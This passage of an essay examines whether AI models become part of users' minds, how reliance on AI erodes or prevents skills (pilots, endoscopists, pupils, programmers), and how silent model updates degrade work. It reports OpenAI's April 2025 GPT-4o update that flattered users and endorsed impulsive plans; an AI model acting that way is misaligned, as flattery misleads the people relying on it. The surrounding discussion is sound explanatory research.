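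Carter and Palermos also discuss Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born without colour vision and wears a device, anchored in his skull, that turns colours into sounds. Police tried to pull it off at a demonstration in 2012. Carter and Palermos think that if the police had scrambled his sense of colour, it would be mere prejudice in favour of flesh to call this damage to property.

Carter and Palermos argue that destroying a device can injure its user even if the device can be replaced, just as destroying a good bionic limb would be an injury even though the limb could be replaced. They concede that a backup can restore most of today's laptops within hours, but the same problem then applies to the online accounts that hold the backups, and they infer that companies such as Google and Apple may owe users more than the law has assumed. They add that using a device changes the user's brain,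 so recovering from its loss may eventually involve retraining as long and distressing as physiotherapy.

This argument does not carry over easily to a retired model. Assault requires intent, and a company that retires a model to free up computing power doesn't normally mean to harm anyone. Carter and Palermos also appeal to the idea that people have exclusive rights of control over themselves and their powers, but millions of customers cannot each have exclusive control over the same model. The analyst's memory entries, saved instructions and past conversations are more like the customised laptop, because they are specific to her. The case for assault would be much stronger if a hacker wiped these records to disable her than if the provider replaced the model and left them intact.

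Grief at losing a model does not settle whether it was part of the user's mind. Some people grieved when they lost access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but people also grieve for friends, who were never parts of their minds. Our moral reactions also give the extended view little support. Ruiz Rivera's *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* examines the suggestion that the extended view fits ethical and legal judgments about objects people rely on better than its rivals do. But someone can think that taking a blind person's cane is a grave wrong without believing that the cane is part of the person. Likewise, a provider's duty to give notice before withdrawing a model, or to let users export their data, can rest on the harm that a sudden loss would do.

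### The danger of lowering one's guard

Clark holds that the less people guard against a source, the more it works like part of the mind. If Otto noticed that someone had been altering his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop counting as part of his mind. Suppose the provider changes the analyst's model on Monday and she finds out on Thursday. On Clark's account, the altered model is part of her mind until Thursday, while its mistakes are going into her files, and stops being part of it when she becomes cautious. Record and Miller note that memory is different, because a recollection that Inga doubts is still hers.

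Not checking a source makes it quick to use but also lets errors through, and the same is true of the brain. The number of errors that get through rises steeply as checking declines. Suppose the analyst checks a randomly chosen share *c* of her briefs and a check always reveals a mistake. On average, she will accept (1 − *c*)/*c* faulty briefs before she catches the first. She will accept one if she checks half her briefs, and 19 if she checks one in twenty. In the second case, if the changed model makes one mistake a day, she will on average catch the first on the twentieth working day. If she checks none, she will never catch a mistake this way.

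Clark responds that some vulnerability is normal, and that people's checking habits are a good guide to how vulnerable they are. Perhaps Otto doesn't worry about forged entries because nobody forges them. This is reasonable for a notebook, since a false address would soon send Otto to the wrong street. But the analyst may not learn for months, if ever, whether a recommendation was sound, so her lack of worry is poor evidence that the model hasn't changed.

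The conflict is sharpest when the same person must both trust the model and test it. In *What 'Extended Me' knows*, Clark acknowledges a fundamental tension between treating tools as parts of the knower and treating knowledge as an exercise of the knower's own skill. A firm can ease the practical difficulty by having a colleague regularly test the model on old files whose outcomes the firm already knows, so that the analyst can use it without stopping to check every sentence. Her trust is still automatic, but it now depends on her colleague's checks. These tests don't help in an outage, and New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries that people who extend themselves into generative AI and other online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

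### When the support serves its maker

Sterelny's saboteurs are outsiders who interfere with other people's tools, but a tool's maker may also design it to work against its user. Philosophers have called this hostile scaffolding. For example, a slot machine's lights, sounds and near misses support a gambler's attention and also keep the gambler paying. The user of such a tool may cooperate fully and be very skilled with it.

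The provider of a model earns money from use, and may earn more if customers stay longer or find it hard to leave. A memory feature can serve both user and provider, since it spares the analyst from repeating herself and gives her more to lose if she moves to a competitor. Dash and colleagues found psychological information about the user in 52% of the memory entries they studied, and personal data as defined by European law in 28%. Such material would be useful to someone who wanted to influence the user, though neither figure shows that anyone has used the entries against users. Margondai and colleagues cite Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who listed manipulation among the risks of "AI extenders", along with dependency and atrophy of the ability that the system extends.

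Tests of accuracy may miss this kind of problem. Suppose a provider took payment to have its model mention certain suppliers first. Every statement in the analyst's briefs could be true, and a colleague who checked them against the accounts would find nothing wrong. To notice the bias, somebody would have to compare the order of recommendations across many briefs, or give the same files to a model from a company with different customers. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* calls for scrutiny of the values designed into such technologies and of the legal and economic arrangements behind them, which an individual user can rarely carry out.

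## How the ability to work without the model is lost

Moss, one of the three analysts in the earlier example, used to write four briefs a day without the model and can now write only one. Moss's skill at reading accounts may have faded from disuse, which psychologists call skill decay. A colleague who joined last year may also manage only one brief a day, because she has used the model since her first week and never learned the work. Someone who still has the skill may stop applying it carefully because the model is nearly always right. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The firm may also lose the know-how if the people who have it leave before anyone learns it from them.

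These losses affect different quantities in the earlier formula. Skill decay pushes U, a person's unaided output now, below U0, its level before they adopted the model. A skill never learned leaves both low, as with the undergraduate who had never coded without ChatGPT. Complacency mainly reduces A, the output with the model, because people fail to catch faulty briefs, and it may not change U. When a firm loses know-how, S falls, because the colleague who would have stepped in can't do the work either. People tend to call all these losses "deskilling", which makes the evidence look more uniform than it is.

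### The operator who only watches

Chemical plants and power stations had these problems long before offices did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens when a computer controls an industrial process and a person stays on to watch it and take over in an emergency. She argued that automation takes away the easy parts of the operator's job and can make the remaining parts harder.

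An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overcorrects, and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch the plant lose their timing and slip back towards the level of a novice. They also take over in emergencies, when something out of the ordinary is usually wrong and the job needs more skill than a routine shift.

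Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge as well as timing. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build it by trying things and seeing the results, an experience that classroom teaching alone can't replace. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have this picture, and neither does an analyst who inherits forty supplier files that only the model has read.

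Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings did not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A control system could also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault was beyond control.

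The findings about watching apply less directly to language models. The purchasing analyst reads and edits what the model writes instead of watching a dial for a rare event, so she gets some practice of her own. Bainbridge's paper is also an argument with examples, and it doesn't measure how fast anyone's skill declined. Perhaps its most far-reaching remark is that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and nobody could expect later operators to have the same skills.

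### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Some employers constantly have to worry about unused skills. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that soldiers must be ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Some of the clearest evidence of how such skills fade comes from aviation. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Because the researchers knew how good the pilots had been at the start, they could measure the decay directly.

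Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether this affects manual flying skills in the same way as not flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and removed the automation in stages.

The pilots' ability to handle the aircraft held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet when the group flew that way towards the airport, they missed 7 of 48 speed assignments, compared with 4 of 48 on full autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of their skills were rusty, especially holding the right speed while breaking off a landing.

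The pilots did much worse at navigation. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft and advances the flight plan from one waypoint to the next. Casner and colleagues had the pilots navigate with older radio beacons instead, which all 16 had learned to use but none had practised with recently. Fifteen could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots made these errors because they did not keep checking where they were and what had to happen next.

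The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong. But when an altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 looked at one that was working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised such faults in their regular training did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar ones.

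Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep these thinking skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (the correlation was 0.56, so wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation). But inattentive people may also do worse on any test, whatever has happened to their skills, and sixteen pilots are too few to separate the two explanations.

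The study also leaves the size of U0 − U unknown. It measured U well, but nobody had given the pilots the same test before they moved to automated aircraft. Its findings fit the 1971 result closely enough that decay is the most likely explanation. If office work follows the same pattern, an analyst who goes back to working without the model will still know how to build a spreadsheet, but is more likely to have trouble noticing that two figures are inconsistent or working out what to look at next.

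### When checking becomes lax

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and what a mistake costs. Suppose that checking a brief takes the analyst ten minutes, which costs her firm £5, and that a check catches four mistakes in five. If a missed mistake costs £1,000, checking pays when more than 5/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.625% of briefs, or one in 160, are faulty. If one brief in 100 is faulty, she should check them all. But more than 99 checks in 100 will find nothing, and she may well come to feel that checking is a waste of time. If she stops, she is complacent in the strict sense. Stopping would be sensible if only one brief in 1,000 were faulty.

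In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this view, complacency has more to do with workload than with laziness, and many firms adopt a model so that each person can handle more files.

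Complacency can be corrected faster than decay. An analyst who learns that the model has been misreading footnotes can start checking properly the same day, if she still knows how. But checking is also practice. If Casner and colleagues are right about pilots who let their minds wander, years of lax checking will gradually cause her skill to decay, and by the time she learns of the problem she will no longer know what to look for.

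### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

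Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, so the rate should, if anything, have risen.

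The timing makes it doubtful that this is decay. It would be surprising if a skill built up over decades faded within three months, particularly when the doctors were still working without the software on many days. Budzyń and colleagues write that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. They say this to rule out an unrelated trend, but it counts equally against decay. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which would be a lapse of attention. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

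There are also possible explanations unrelated to AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry may miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below their earlier unaided rate. That difference could be chance, but it suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

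Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a study better suited to finding lasting loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was no different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

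The trial found neither decay nor learning. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, though a lasting drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. People who barely rely on a tool should not be expected to lose much by using it, so the result may not apply to the purchasing analyst, who relies on hers all day.

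Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If attention drops only while people are used to having help, the drop would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. This is plausible, but nobody has yet followed the same doctors from regular use of the software to giving it up. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, found that detection without the software held steady after its introduction, and that doctors with high detection rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. However, the study covered three years, and doctors may have improved in that time for many other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, counted only the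 Polish study as direct evidence that unaided performance falls after exposure to AI, and treated it as an early signal.

### Pupils and programmers who never learned

The evidence is stronger for skills that people fail to acquire. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered roughly 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers.

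KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils who practised with GPT Base solved 48% more problems than pupils who had only their books, but scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Pupils with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the textbook group. The hints therefore prevented nearly all of the harm but brought no lasting gain. Practice scores alone would have made both AI groups look far ahead.

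The pupils with GPT Base learned less of the new material than their classmates did. They didn't lose mathematics they had already mastered, although people often describe the result as pupils getting worse at the subject. The tests came at the end of the same sessions, so the trial doesn't show whether the pupils caught up when they revised for later exams.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked the same question about working programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

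The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, probably because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group was also not significantly faster overall, since some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the AI, though four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

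How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. Four people who had the AI write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their bugs took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. Two who had it generate code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

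This too is missed learning, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Someone who uses Trio every day for a month might make up the difference, or might go on delegating and fall further behind. Such experiments are hard to run. In the first preparatory study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions.

Missed learning is different from a gain that disappears along with the tool, though the two are easily confused. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science tasks with AI but not once they lost access. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had lost no ability, because they had never been able to do this work without AI. In the terms used earlier, A fell back to U, and U equaled U0. By contrast,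 customer-support agents in another study kept their gains during outages.

### Giving up sooner

A person may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through 12 fraction problems, and the rest worked alone. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Those who had had GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

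That gap is probably too large. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass this test by copying from the AI. The test removed about a quarter of the people working alone and hardly any of those with AI. The second trial therefore excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. A third trial, using reading comprehension questions, found 76% against 89%.

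Participants could also skip problems without penalty. Those who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems in the first trial, compared with 11% for the others. The figures were 10% and 7% in the second trial, a difference that could be chance, and 8% and 1% in the reading trial. In each trial, the extra skipping could account for about half of the gap in correct answers. The rest must come from wrong answers. The participants who had lost the AI had probably learned less, since the others had just worked through 11 or 12 similar fraction problems by themselves.

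In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, nearly the same as people who had never had AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the lower score.

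Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel unusually slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of. The trials did not test either idea. Participants may instead have persisted less because they were annoyed at losing a tool halfway through a task that paid the same whether they tried or not. An analyst with a contract to renew has more reason to persist than they did.

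The whole experiment took about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed. People don't forget fractions that quickly, so the result can't be evidence of decay. It shows a mixture of missed practice and reduced effort, and the effects of either might be gone by the next morning. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use. They cite a longer-term trial in which Barcaui (2025) found lasting deficits among undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT, but that finding again concerns what students learned in the first place.

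The most publicised study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), adds little to this. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting from their own essays. Only 18 people came back for the session in which some of them had to write without the AI for the first time. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples, and other critics have questioned the analysis and reporting of the brain recordings. People would be expected to show less brain activity when a machine is doing part of the task, so the result doesn't show that the writers had lost any ability.

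### What an organisation forgets

A purchasing department can lose know-how even if none of its members forgets anything. Linda Argote and colleagues made this measurable with records from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. The yards needed fewer hours of labour per ship as they gained experience. Argote and colleagues asked whether old experience kept its value, using a model which in simple form is:

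K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the yard's stock of know-how in month t, q(t) is what it produces that month, and λ is the share of the previous month's know-how that it retains. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing. Argote and colleagues estimated a value well below 1, so a yard that stopped building would soon lose much of what it had learned. Peter Thompson later rebuilt the data from archives and found much slower forgetting. Lanier Benkard also found forgetting in the production of the Lockheed TriStar airliner.

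Suppose a purchasing department writes 200 briefs a month by hand and keeps 95% of its know-how from one month to the next. Its stock of know-how, counted in briefs, settles at 200/(1 − 0.95) = 4,000. If it then gives nine briefs in ten to a model, the stock falls to about 2,350 after a year and eventually to 400, a tenth of the original. This assumes that briefs written by the model add nothing to the department's know-how. If checking a model's draft teaches an analyst half as much as writing a brief, the stock settles at 2,200 instead. The studies of ships and aircraft do not help us choose between these figures, because they all concern people doing the work themselves.

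Know-how also passes between people, often when a newcomer asks a question. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior software developers. In 12 of its 13 accounts, the juniors now asked an AI instead of senior colleagues how to implement something, which syntax to use or which library to choose. They still went to senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. This division may be sensible, since an outside model can't know a firm's own rules, but senior colleagues no longer hear the simple questions that used to show them what a junior did not understand. Most interviewees thought they learned less deeply with AI, and one expected never to be as good as someone who had grown up without it. These are the developers' own impressions, and the study did not test their skills.

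A more worrying argument is that models could reduce the supply of new experts. Juniors become experts largely by doing routine work. If a model does that work more cheaply, firms have less reason to hire juniors, and years later they will have fewer people who can tell when the model is wrong. Bainbridge's remark about later generations of plant operators is an early version of this argument. A single firm may not worry, because it can recruit experts trained elsewhere, but this stops working if every firm relies on others to train them.

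The delay makes the argument hard to test. A firm that hires six juniors a year, half of whom become senior after eight years and then stay for another 16, would have 6 × 0.5 × 16 = 48 senior staff. If it cut its hiring to two juniors a year, it would still have 48 seniors eight years later, and the number would then fall by two a year until it reached 16. For the first eight years, the firm would save money and check work as well as before. People who started work after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 have had about four years on the job, so hardly any of them would have reached a senior post even if they had been trained as juniors were before.

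Economists have some data on the first step. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of older workers. Other economists think higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic explain at least part of this. The later steps are still predictions, which could prove wrong if models become reliable enough to need much less expert checking, or if firms find other ways to train people.

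Firms are unlikely to detect this problem early by tracking their use of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records show people applying skills they already have, and reveal very little about whether newcomers are acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and for short periods. The paper argues that existing records cannot show whether AI is eroding skills on a large scale, and it does not claim that this is already happening. In the purchasing department, a dashboard might show that a new recruit and a veteran each produced ten briefs yesterday, but not which of them could have written four without the model.

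## When the model changes but keeps its name

A silent update, in which a provider changes a model without renaming it or giving clear notice, can make a person's work worse (A falls) while their own skill stays the same (U is unchanged).

### What can change behind one name

A name such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 covers more than a trained model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by where they happen. A provider can retrain the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or store them less precisely to save money. It can also change the system around the model, such as the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, the filters that screen for unsafe content, or the time the model may spend on an answer. Or it can send the user's message to a different model. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a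 router that picks between them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to separate the model from the deployed system.

The best-known case of retraining is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

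OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Users' approval was weak evidence, since people often enjoy agreement. The purchasing analyst might well have given a thumbs-up to a model that shared her good opinion of a supplier. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It changed the hidden instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

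Hidden instructions alone can make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the models in Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

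Two earlier changes had annoyed users of the same tool. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the tool sometimes appeared to freeze. Anthropic explained the change in the product, but most users kept the new default. It reversed the change a month later. The other change contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the tool discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model seem forgetful until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

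Routing is harder for users to see. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder read as a broader category. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened.

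A more careful model may well be better for someone in distress. But users can't tell from a general announcement which of their answers came from a different model. If the analyst asked about a supplier after a fatal accident at its factory, two paragraphs of the same brief might come from different models without her noticing.

Providers also change a model's output by accident. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. That share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second fault corrupted text on some servers, and the third came from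 a bug in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's code for a particular chip. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

### Telling a real change from a change of mood

Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the 2025 faults. In March 2026, however, it had trouble distinguishing similar reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

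Complaints are hard to interpret because users change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who have used better models may judge an old one more harshly even if it hasn't changed. The paper tests this by looking for changes in how people judged the same pair of unchanged models, using about 1.26 million votes from blind comparisons between May 2023 and August 2024. It accepts that some complaints are justified. In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared ChatGPT's underlying model as it stood in March 2023 with the version running that June, and found that its behaviour had changed on several tasks.

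Software can monitor for changes more consistently. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces of text. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. They monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The monitoring could not show what had caused the changes or whether they had harmed anyone's work.

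At GPT-4.1's prices, this method costs about $0.14 a year for each service, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, 23% of the reachable services did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output and costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. Such alarms react to very small changes, so the analyst would learn that something had changed but not whether the model still read footnotes correctly.

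### How a more accurate model can lead to worse work

Flattery and faulty servers hurt users by making a model worse. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that an update can also hurt users even when it makes the system more accurate. People who work with a system learn where it makes mistakes, so they check it there and trust it elsewhere. An update can move the errors to places they don't check.

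In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of this, keeps trusting the advice and misjudges some of those patients.

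Bansal and colleagues call a mistake a new error if the old version handled the same case correctly. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

C is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new version fails every case the old one got right. The paper also defines a narrower standard, local compatibility, for a particular user. An update meets it if the new version is right in every case where that user trusted the old version and the old version was right.

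The score can mislead. Suppose the analyst gives a model 1,000 tasks. The old version often misreads footnotes, so she checks every brief that relies on them and always catches the mistake. The new version reads footnotes better but sometimes confuses one year's figures with another's, an error she has never had reason to check for.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 100 | 70 |
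| Errors where she checks | 80 | 30 |
| Errors elsewhere, which slip through | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the finished work | 98% | 96% |

The model's accuracy has risen, but the number of uncaught errors has doubled. She checks as diligently as before, so this is not automation complacency. She is also unlikely to notice the increase from her own experience, because she now catches 30 mistakes where she used to catch 80, which makes the new version look much better to her than it is.

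The compatibility score, C, would not look alarming either. At least 20 of the 40 uncaught errors must be new, because the old version made only 20 errors outside the area she checks. If those 20 are the only new errors, the new version keeps 880 of the old version's 900 correct answers, and C is 97.8%. If all 70 errors are new, C is 92.2%. Every new error lowers C by the same amount, but only the ones she doesn't catch hurt her.

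Bansal and colleagues tested the mechanism with paid online workers. The workers sorted 150 invented objects into defective and sound with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. They could accept its advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the correct answer another way and earn nothing. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

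Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update added no new errors, the workers' scores improved. When it moved the errors to different kinds of object, they scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The task was artificial, and its heavy penalty for a missed mistake made moving the errors especially damaging to scores. The workers also found out after every object whether they had been right. The analyst might wait months to learn that, so she would probably adapt more slowly.

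*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly people adapt when an AI's advice gets worse. Participants chose a good move in about 70% of trials before the AI's quality dropped, 21% of the next five trials, and 33% of the five after that. Of the 48 participants whose starting scores were high enough to analyse, only about four regained 90% of their earlier performance. Their first answers, given before they used the AI, hardly changed, so the loss came from how they used the AI and not from a decline in their own ability. However, ten trials are very few, and the AI's quality dropped much more steeply than it would in most updates.

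### How often new language models break old answers

Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility between versions of simple prediction programs. They trained the first version on 200 cases and the second on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Few commercial updates involve such a jump in data, so these figures are weak evidence about language models.

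More recent studies have measured new errors in language models directly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call them "negative flips", and their negative flip rate is 1 − C. They compared successive versions of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points, but the newer versions got some questions wrong that the older ones had answered correctly. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the new version in each of five updates failed 10 to 17 problems that the old version had solved, which was always at least 8% of the problems the old version had solved.

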